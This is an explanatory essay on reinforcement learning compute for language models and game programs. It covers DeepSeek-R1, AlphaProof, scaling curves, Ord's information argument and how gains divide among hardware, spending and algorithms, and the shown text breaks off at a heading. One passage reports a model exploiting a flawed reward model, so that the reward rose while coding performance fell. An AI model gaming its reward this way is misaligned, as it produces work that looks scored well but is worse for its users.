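A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Pretraining adjusts its weights until it predicts existing text well. The model writes by picking a token according to its predictions, adding it to the text and predicting again. It can therefore serve as a policy, with the text so far as the situation and each token as an action.

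In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a question, and a checker scores each one, for example by comparing its final answer with the known answer or by running a program against tests. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. In its simplest form, the update for one attempt is

**change in weights = α (r − b) ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(y | x)**

where x is the question, y the attempt, and π(y | x) the probability that the current weights θ give to writing it. The reward is r, the average reward for that question is b, and α is the learning rate. Ronald Williams published this rule, known as REINFORCE, in 1992, the year of TD-Gammon.

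Suppose the model makes 16 attempts and four are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes every token of a correct attempt more likely, including those in unnecessary steps, because the reward doesn't show which tokens mattered. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

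*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this rule called GRPO, which calculates the average reward from the group of attempts. PPO, the method behind OpenAI Five, usually estimates that average with a second network, which for a language model is about as large as the model being trained. GRPO doesn't need the second network. It keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update and adds a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

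The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received rewards only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Over 10,400 training steps, it made about 5.3 million attempts, 16 at each of 32 questions per step, and learned from each attempt once.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's network has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Writing a token takes about two operations per weight used, comparing it with a reference copy of the model takes two more, and learning from it takes six. Assuming the attempts averaged 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, the reinforcement learning run took 1 to 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so reinforcement learning used 0.3 to 0.6 percent as many operations, but it used nearly 4 percent as many GPU-hours.

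Each GPU-hour of reinforcement learning did only a sixth to a twelfth as much arithmetic as a GPU-hour of pretraining, probably because the model had to write its own attempts. It generates each attempt one token at a time, and the GPU spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. In pretraining the text already exists, so the GPU can process thousands of tokens at once.

Checking can also be slow. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took too long, much as slow simulators limited training on some games.

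Many tasks, such as writing a helpful reply, have no single correct answer to check against. For these, DeepSeek trained a separate network, called a reward model, on 66,000 pairs of better and worse replies. The language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. Cheaper computing would not have solved this problem, because more training on a flawed reward can make the model worse.

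### Why pretraining has to come first

A backgammon program with random weights still gets useful feedback, because even random play ends with a winner. In self-play, half of the program's attempts to win succeed from the start.

A language model with random weights writes almost nothing but gibberish. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can write 10<sup>50</sup> different ten-token sequences. Even if a billion billion of them were correct proofs, its chance of writing one would be 1 in 10<sup>32</sup>. Millions of attempts would almost certainly earn no reward, and making the chips 10,000 times cheaper would hardly change that.

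Pretraining greatly raises the odds that a model will produce a correct answer to learn from. If a model answers a question correctly 15.6 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is right is 1 − 0.844<sup>16</sup>, or 93 percent. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 1.6 percent. Questions vary in difficulty, so the model learns first from those it can sometimes answer, and that progress helps it begin to answer harder ones.

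Guo and colleagues attribute part of their success to the pretraining data, which contained a lot of mathematics and code. It also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added these deliberately. The network could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out the good ones. DeepSeek's early attempts on smaller pretrained models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, had produced no meaningful gains.

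Size alone doesn't explain those failures. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists a later model with only 7 billion weights that reached 56.4 percent on the same competition after reinforcement learning without intermediate training on worked solutions. That model started from a different pretrained network, so the quality of pretraining probably matters too.

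### DeepSeek's bill

DeepSeek-R1, the publicly released model, went through further training stages to make its reasoning readable and its replies more helpful. Guo and colleagues priced the work at $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The pretraining figures come from *LLMs4All* (2025) and are for DeepSeek-V3, the model family the starting network came from.

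| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.7 million | $5.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, but the full cost of building R1 also includes pretraining, salaries and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a model with 30 billion weights. Such experiments can cost more than the successful run. In a 2026 comparison of OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a small share of each company's spending on computing for research and development.

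Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of the computing, though public figures are incomplete. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. By then OpenAI had used more than ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on its o3 model as on o1, and xAI reported a similar increase from Grok-3 to Grok-4.

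In a second-hand account, the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) says the software company Cursor went further with its coding model Composer 1.5. Cursor reportedly increased reinforcement learning 20-fold on the same pretrained network, so that training after pretraining used more computing than pretraining itself. The ratio between the two depends on how much computing the original network took to pretrain. Anthropic now thinks the public should be able to track how computing is allocated, and made this one of three measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

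### AlphaProof's 180,000 TPU-days

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows how much computing reinforcement learning can require when it is the main part of a project. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes training it to write proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. AlphaProof combines a tree search like AlphaZero's with a language model of 3 billion weights, which suggests the next steps of a proof and estimates how many remain.

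AlphaProof also began with pretraining on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. It then learned from 300,000 steps in human proofs, which took only about 10 TPU-days. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of its Gemini language model to translate about a million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. The translation took 100,000 TPU-days. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving the resulting statements. It learned only from successful attempts.

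The main reinforcement learning run took another 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 per TPU-hour, the two stages together would have cost $9 million to $13 million. Pretraining the 3-billion-weight network would have taken only about 7,000 TPU-days on the same type of chip at 40 percent of peak speed, even if every weight had processed all 12 trillion tokens that passed through the network. So in AlphaProof, unlike R1-Zero, reinforcement learning used many times more compute than pretraining the network. That comparison leaves out the pretraining of Gemini, which AlphaProof needed for its supply of problems.

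For the hardest problems, DeepMind ran reinforcement learning again. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of a problem, many of them easier, and AlphaProof trained on these until it could prove the original. The easier variants gave it rewards that the original problem did not. Hubert and colleagues measured the benefit on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a university competition:

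| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the same assumed prices, 500 TPU-days per problem cost $24,000 to $36,000. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, each after two to three days of this extra training. A separate program solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score. Hubert and colleagues expect later systems to need less computing, since achieving a result for the first time often takes more computing than repeating it. This had been true for Dota 2, where OpenAI's Rerun needed less computing than the original system.

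### A curve with a ceiling

Until 2025, nobody had published a large systematic study of how much a language model gains from more reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200s, which would cost about $1.2 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Most of their tests used a model with 8 billion weights and a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured how often the model solved them.

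They described the results with an S-shaped curve:

**R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> / C)<sup>B</sup>)**

R is the share of attempts that succeed after an amount of computing C, R<sub>0</sub> is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling that R approaches. At C<sub>mid</sub> the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. When B is 2, about its value for the paper's best method, doubling the computing from C<sub>mid</sub> brings the model to 80 percent of the gain, and quadrupling it to 94 percent. Beyond that, more computing adds very little.

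Khatri and colleagues' largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it correctly predicted the second half. They used three repeats of a smaller run to estimate the uncertainty in the ceiling, which was about two percentage points.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" reported that the performance ceiling differed between methods. The paper's own recipe, ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 61 percent, higher than those of the tested recipes from DeepSeek and other developers. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer relying on short tests could end up with a worse model. Larger batches and longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, raised it much further and overtook the small model's final result with a sixth of the computing for reinforcement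 learning, not counting the larger model's pretraining.

One gain came from reducing a rounding problem. The GPUs that generate attempts and those that train on them run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities even with identical weights. Training used a correction like IMPALA's for these differences. Calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers made the differences smaller and raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Shorter numbers had reduced the cost of arithmetic, but extra computing could not recover the performance lost by using them in this layer.

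Most other changes affected only speed. For example, fewer GPUs sat idle when the writers kept writing while the learner updated the weights, but the ceiling stayed nearly the same. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from the finished recipe, including the 32-bit correction, the ceiling usually moved very little. The improvements evidently overlap, so their separate gains can't be added together.

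A ceiling is also hard to tell from slow but continuing progress. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one in which each doubling of computing improves performance by the same amount. Both fit its training data almost perfectly, because most runs stop long before the S-shaped curve flattens. In mathematics, predictions were reliable up to about twice the computing used for the fit, but they were less reliable in programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues also tested their predictions mostly over one doubling of computing. Their curves are a good way to choose between methods before an expensive run, but weaker evidence of where progress would stop.

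### Fifty bits per GPU-hour

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning gives a language model very little information for the computing it uses. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds. In pretraining, every token shows the model what came next, which provides up to 16 bits at first and about 3 once the model predicts well. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which provides at most one bit. On long software engineering tasks, it may receive one bit per million tokens.

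Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides a thousand to a million times less information per unit of computing than pretraining does. DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with this. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts provided at most 5.3 million bits about correct answers, or about 50 bits per GPU-hour. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens, at 3 bits each, provided about 16 million bits per GPU-hour, roughly 300,000 times as many.

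Tesauro had made a similar calculation for backgammon, where each game provides only a bit or two of information. That was enough to train TD-Gammon because its network had just 8,000 weights and each game took little computation. DeepSeek's network has 671 billion weights, and one attempt can take more arithmetic than TD-Gammon's entire training.

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in his argument. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and pretraining may fall further below its limit than reinforcement learning does. A checker that gives partial credit could provide more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since whether a proof works matters more than the exact wording of a careless internet comment.

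R1-Zero suggests that a small amount of information can have a large effect if the network already has the necessary skills and only has to learn when to use them. Its 5.3 million bits would fit in less than a megabyte, yet they raised its competition score fivefold. This doesn't refute Ord's more specific prediction that reinforcement learning will mainly improve performance on the tasks developers train on. Pretraining on a wide range of text, by contrast, had often produced abilities that nobody had planned.

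In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates directly from OpenAI's published results that using 10,000 times as much computing for reinforcement learning typically improved scores as much as letting the model use 100 times as much computing to answer. Other researchers estimate that a 1,000-fold increase in computing for answers helps about as much as a 100-fold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one early GPT model to the next. In the essay version of the paper, Ord combines these estimates and concludes that one such step would take about a million times as much computing for reinforcement learning. Ord attributes the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 to developers having started with very little of this computing.

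Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both objections are reasonable. Ord's estimate depends on a handful of models from one company, and a better method could change the ratio. But the falling cost of abilities that models already have doesn't show that the next improvement will be cheap.

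Figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 make reinforcement learning look better. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and, as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, lists the losses next to scores on an index of overall ability:

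| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same pretrained network as GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Training after pretraining added up to 22 points, while scaling up pretraining about tenfold for GPT-4.5 added only 10. But o1 and o3 write much longer reasoning before they answer, so part of their advantage comes from extra computing that users pay for with every answer. Ord considers this longer reasoning the main benefit of reinforcement learning, and these scores don't separate its effect from that of the training itself.

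### Prices, budgets and methods

Pretraining DeepSeek's network required much cheaper hardware than was available in 1992. On an IBM Model 340, it would have taken about 7 billion years and used up $67 trillion worth of workstations. Even with computing 10,000 times cheaper, as in Schmidhuber's statement, it would have cost $6.7 billion.

Prices explain much less of the change since 2018. A 2018 Google TPU rented for about the same price as an H800 but did about an eighth as much arithmetic per hour. On those TPUs, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would have cost about $1.6 million and the pretraining about $45 million, assuming the programs could use them as efficiently. The total is not far above the estimates for OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero's longer run. A rich laboratory could have afforded DeepSeek's run in 2018, but nobody had the pretrained network or knew that it would be worth building.

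Larger budgets produced the first such networks. Ord estimates that pretraining computing grew a millionfold from GPT-1 to GPT-4, in about five years. At Epoch AI's rate, chips became only about four times cheaper per operation in that time, so nearly all of the increase came from buying more chips and running them for longer. Larger budgets also explain the later tenfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning from o1 to o3, because it took OpenAI only months and prices could not have fallen much in that time.

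Better methods then made the networks cheaper to train. *LLMs4All* cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a figure of $5.6 million for DeepSeek less than two years later. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4 figure comes from outside estimates, but chip prices probably fell by less than half in that time, too little to explain a 9- to 18-fold gap. Among the better methods, DeepSeek used only a small part of its network for each token.

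The choice of training method also matters after pretraining. DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 32 billion weights and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone, and it scored 47 percent on the mathematics competition. The same pretrained model scored 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it to imitate solutions written by R1. A smaller network can therefore copy good ways to reason from a large network that has already found them, without repeating the search.

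## How much came from hardware, spending and algorithms

Between TD-Gammon in 1992 and DQN in 2013, the price of computing fell much faster than training runs grew, so cheaper hardware is enough to explain the increase in training compute. Cheaper hardware explains very little of the increase after 2013. AlphaGo Zero used about 120 million times as many operations as DQN four years later, when a dollar bought perhaps six times as much computing. Larger budgets and fuller use of the chips account for the rest. The contribution of better algorithms is harder to isolate, because researchers needed computing to find them and some of them help only in large runs.

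### The cases side by side

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Cost then | Cost of a later repeat | Algorithmic step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, 40 hidden units | 1992 | 10<sup>13</sup> | One workstation | $360 | 4 cents, with computing 10,000 times cheaper | Temporal-difference learning with self-play |
| DQN | 2013 | 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> | One graphics card | $3 to $11 | About $1 in 2021, for the longer run of 2015 | Replay at large scale, later a target network |
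| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 2017 | 6.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> for learning, 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> with self-play | Thousands of TPUs | $35 million | A few thousand dollars in 2026, for a strong Go program | Training on the program's own searches |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 6.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Up to 1,536 GPUs for learning, plus others for play | $29 million | $5.6 million (Rerun) | PPO with very large batches |
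| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 384 TPUs | $0.8 million | – | Imitation, then a league of opponents |
| DeepNash | 2022 | – | 1,024 TPUs | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 (Ataraxos) | A reference policy that stops self-play from cycling |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2025 | 1 to 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, after 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> of pretraining | H800 GPUs | $0.2 million, after $5.6 million of pretraining | – | Pretraining on text, then rewards for correct answers |

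Costs in the same row are easier to compare than costs in the same column, because they were estimated differently for different systems. The costs for TD-Gammon and DQN are a share of the machine's purchase price, assuming it lasts two years, and the others are rental prices. The AlphaStar figure is for 12 agents that each used 32 TPUs for 44 days, or about 405,000 TPU-hours, at $2 an hour. It leaves out the processors that ran StarCraft II, which is one reason it looks so low next to the figure for OpenAI Five.

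Every repeat cost less than the original, for different reasons. Hardware accounts for all of the saving on TD-Gammon but didn't contribute to Rerun's. Newer chips and better methods contributed about equally for Go, while better methods saved more than newer chips for Stratego.

### Dividing out the price of computing

If we divide the growth in training compute by the growth in price-performance, the rest must come from more machines, longer runs or better use of each machine. The next table does this using Schmidhuber's rule that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years, which is within the range of measured rates.

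| From | To | Growth in training compute | Growth in price-performance | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | DQN | 280 | 16,000 | 1/57 |
| TD-Gammon | AlphaGo Zero, learning only | 65 million | 100,000 | 650 |
| TD-Gammon | AlphaGo Zero, with self-play | 33 billion | 100,000 | 330,000 |
| TD-Gammon | AlphaStar | 11 billion | 250,000 | 44,000 |
| DQN | AlphaGo Zero, learning only | 230,000 | 6.3 | 37,000 |
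| DQN | AlphaGo Zero, with self-play | 120 million | 6.3 | 19 million |
| DQN | AlphaStar | 39 million | 16 | 2.5 million |

The first row implies that a DQN run should have cost 1/57 as much as TD-Gammon's, or about $6 in 1992 dollars. That is roughly $10 in 2013 dollars, which is at the upper end of the estimate in the first table.

AlphaStar's costs suggest a different split from the rule's. A Model 340 workstation cost about $1.08 an hour over two years, or $2.50 in 2025 dollars, slightly more than an hour on a TPU. TD-Gammon used one workstation and AlphaStar used 384 TPUs, so DeepMind spent about 310 times as much per hour. The run also lasted about three times as long, making it about 1,000 times as expensive. The remaining growth, about 11 million-fold, came from more computing per dollar, far above the rule's 250,000. Google had designed its TPUs for this kind of arithmetic, while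 the rule describes computing in general.

On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computing therefore accounted for 54 percent of the growth from TD-Gammon to AlphaStar by the rule, and 70 percent by the machines' actual costs. Both figures are rough because TD-Gammon's training compute is uncertain by a factor of about four and the estimates leave out running StarCraft II. From DQN to AlphaStar, cheaper computing accounted for only 16 percent of the growth by the same rule.

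The amount left over differs by a factor of 500 between the two AlphaGo Zero figures. The figure with self-play is the right one here, because TD-Gammon's total also includes the arithmetic for choosing moves and DeepMind's money mostly paid for playing. But spending would then have had to rise 330,000-fold, from TD-Gammon's $360 to $119 million in 1992 dollars. That is several times any estimate of what the run cost, so the rule again underestimates the contribution of TPUs.

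AlphaGo Zero also used its chips much more fully than DQN, which ran at about half a percent of its graphics card's peak speed. If AlphaGo Zero reached a typical 30 to 50 percent, it used 60 to 100 times as large a share of each chip's peak speed. That reduces the remaining factor of 19 million to between 190,000 and 310,000. Multiplying by DQN's cost of $3 to $11 gives $0.6 million to $3.4 million, in line with estimates of what AlphaGo Zero cost Google. Fuller use of the chips therefore contributed more to the growth after 2013 than cheaper chips did.

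### The same change across the field

Training compute began growing faster across machine learning as a whole at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) collected figures for more than 120 important systems built since the 1950s. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning and about every six months afterwards, with the change somewhere between 2010 and 2012. Under Schmidhuber's rule, the compute a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, so the money spent on a typical training run can hardly have grown in the half-century before deep learning.

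In 2015 and 2016, big companies began training a separate group of very large systems, such as AlphaGo. These used 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as other systems of the same year. Their training compute doubled about every ten months, compared with every six months for the general trend. The same summary puts total growth since 2010 at a factor of 10 billion. That is too large for the general trend, because doubling every six months for twelve years gives a factor of about 17 million. The figure probably compares a small system from 2010 with the largest one from 2022.

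Epoch AI's later data on 428 models give a headline estimate that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The accompanying regression gives 4.7-fold, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to spending. Price-performance improved by a third to a half each year, which accounts for 19 to 27 percent of 4.4-fold growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest, about threefold a year, came from more chips, longer runs and better use of the chips.

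Game programs led this growth for a while. When AlphaStar appeared in October 2019, the largest language model in the table had used less than a third as much computing. No later game program in the table has used as much computing as AlphaStar, but xAI's language model Grok 4 used about 4,500 times as much in 2025. Spending shifted to language models, which had paying customers.

### Old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones

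Computing and algorithms have both improved almost every year, so it is hard to separate their effects by looking at results over time. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to do so in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* by comparing the playing strength of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and of 104 Go programs, with the computing each used. In chess, ten times as much computing was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing explained 88 percent of the variation in strength. In Go, the gain was 246 points, but computing explained only 49 percent of the variation.

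By a rough estimate, computing supplied about 90 percent of the yearly progress in both Go and chess. Go programs used about twice as much computing each year as the year before, which at 246 points per factor of ten should add 74 points a year, and they gained 84. Chess programs used 38 percent more each year, which should add 34 points, and they gained about 38. The percentages above are not shares of this progress, and the 49 percent for Go means only that programs with similar computing differed greatly in strength.

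When algorithms and machines improve together, a regression on computing alone attributes the gains from both to computing. Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in which more computing improves results, and by arguing that the owners of big machines would not have paid for them if they didn't help. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't show that better algorithms contributed only the remaining tenth.

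A cleaner test is to run a program on a machine from another period. A study cited by Thompson and colleagues found that a modern chess program on a 100 MHz 486 personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing. If the 486 was a thousand times slower than Deep Blue for this purpose, then at 242 Elo points per factor of ten, the better software added about 730 points. Old chess programs also become much stronger on modern machines, so either better hardware or better software could have brought programs to that level.

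Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found a more even split. The estimates for chess and Go were noisy but consistent with hardware producing about half of the progress. In most of the fields Grace examined, which also included factoring large numbers and simulating physics, gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

To measure algorithmic progress in neural networks, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained later image-recognition networks until each was as accurate as AlexNet had been in 2012, and counted the operations required. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Moore's law would have cut the price of each operation by a factor of 11 over those seven years. Together, the two improvements should have made the same accuracy nearly 500 times cheaper, with algorithms responsible for 61 percent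 of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

Hernandez and Brown also found that, a year after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero reached the same level with an eighth of the computing. In translation, a new network design surpassed one from three years earlier with 1/61 of the computing. They warned that they had only a few data points, from tasks that researchers had worked on intensively.

Their method has another limit, which matters more for reinforcement learning. It compares two algorithms that both reach the target, so it can't measure the gain from the first algorithm to reach it. If more training would never have brought DQN without replay or a target network up to the full version's scores, the contribution of those two components can't be expressed as a finite saving in computing. OpenAI acknowledges in its analysis that the first achievement of a capability may reduce the computing required from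 an impossible amount to a large one.

### Faster progress since 2023

Recent estimates for language models give algorithms a larger role. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined scores from many tests into one scale, then separated the gains due to training compute from those due to software. It found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability. If training compute also grows 4.4-fold a year, software accounts for 55 percent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Cheaper hardware accounts for about a tenth, and larger budgets for most of the remainder.

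MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the gain much higher, at 16- to 60-fold a year, based on how quickly developers matched each level of ability with less computing than the previous best. A commenter objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely believed to have used a lot of computing to make up for inefficient methods, so any model that later matched them seemed like a huge advance. The objection is convincing because the rate a developer can sustain depends on the best existing methods, and a wasteful predecessor is weak evidence about those.

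In December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main driver of recent growth in capabilities. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that set new standards. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> and Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, both from early 2025. Anthropic was building better models with less than half the training compute OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 a year or more earlier, which neither cheaper chips nor bigger training runs can explain.

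Some of the improvement came after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability.

Anthropic's total use of computing was still growing very quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions, and some for the experiments that produce better algorithms. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with algorithms having driven the results.

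Prices charged to users have fallen faster still. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered questions on a PhD-level science test with 75 percent accuracy at 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, the same accuracy cost 0.04 cents a question.

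If a dollar bought 49 percent more computing each year, hardware accounted for about 16 percent of the fall in the price of answers, measured on a logarithmic scale. Everything else, including algorithms and profit margins, would then have made answers about nine times cheaper each year. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors catch up. Their detailed data cover three years, and rougher evidence extends the trend to 2021.

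Other measurements disagree widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects several earlier ones in its introduction, citing annual price falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted more than 21,000 posted prices for model quality and found that the adjusted price fell by only about half in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling altogether, because reasoning models used more tokens per task, which cancelled out the lower price per token.

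These studies measure the cost of using a finished model, so they don't directly show how much cheaper training became. Training costs fell more slowly in the cases here. The cost of a strong Go program fell roughly a thousandfold in the nine years after AlphaGo Zero, or a little over twofold a year. From DeepNash to Ataraxos, the cost fell 500-fold in about four years, or nearly fivefold a year, which is closer to the recent pace.

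### Why the shares cannot simply be added

Every percentage above treats hardware and algorithms as separate contributions that can be multiplied together. That fails when a better algorithm saves more in a large run than in a small one. The usual measure of an algorithm's benefit is its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C operations to reach some result and the new one needs

**C / f(C)**

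then f(C) is the gain. If f is 10 at every scale, it makes no difference whether the better algorithm or the faster computer comes first. If f grows with C, the order matters.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this for language models. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms reduced the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern network and undid its improvements one at a time. Most saved less than half of the computing. Multiplied together, the separate gains would reduce computing by a factor of 21.7, but the measured reduction from all the improvements combined was only a factor of 7.9. Some improvements evidently solve the same problem, so adding the second one helps less.

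They then trained networks of different sizes. The important comparison was between the long short-term memory, which OpenAI Five also used, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed about 8 times less computing. To reach a higher level it needed 29 times less, and at the scale of the largest runs in 2017 the estimated gain was 77-fold. Extending the trend to 2023 implies a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements they studied. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of this gain came from switching to transformers and from better balancing network size against the amount of text.

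The extrapolation is long, since their largest network had 29 million weights and the runs they wanted to explain were many thousands of times larger. But their measurements support the direction of the result well, and the direction is enough to undermine the estimates of how much hardware, spending and algorithms each contributed.

If computing grows a thousandfold, and the gain from a new algorithm rises from 8-fold to 77-fold over that range, the two together are equivalent to using 77,000 times the original computing with the old algorithm.

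| Order | Credit to computing | Credit to the algorithm | Computing's share (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing first, then the algorithm | 1,000 | 77 | 61% |
| Algorithm first, then computing | 9,625 | 8 | 82% |

Both rows describe the same progress. The 21-percentage-point difference between them comes from the combination of more compute and better algorithms, so more data could not show how much belongs to each. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this problem is small for AI companies that measure algorithmic progress every few months, because the size of their runs changes little between measurements. The problem could be very large over the 27 years from TD-Gammon to AlphaStar.

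An experiment can avoid part of the problem by testing every combination of methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public training methods from different years between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from those years, and trained a small model on each pair. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model design by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent. Most of the saving came from choosing better text, so "algorithms" can be a misleading name for everything that isn't hardware.

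Patel and Han still think that model design mattered more than its factor of 3.7 suggests, because much of the research made larger runs possible. A bigger computer doesn't help if the network becomes unstable at large sizes. Similarly, in games, DeepMind's thousands of TPUs could not have trained AlphaGo Zero's 80-layer network without residual blocks or some similar technique.

Cheaper computing also helps improve algorithms, because researchers choose between methods by trying them, as Khatri and colleagues did for language models, and can afford to try more. A hundred attempts at DQN would have cost a few hundred dollars in 2013 and millions in 1992. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in computing also speeds up algorithmic progress. A researcher who records only the cost of the final run and attributes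 everything else to algorithms will therefore credit algorithms with results that depended on spending on computing.

### Was computing the main limit?

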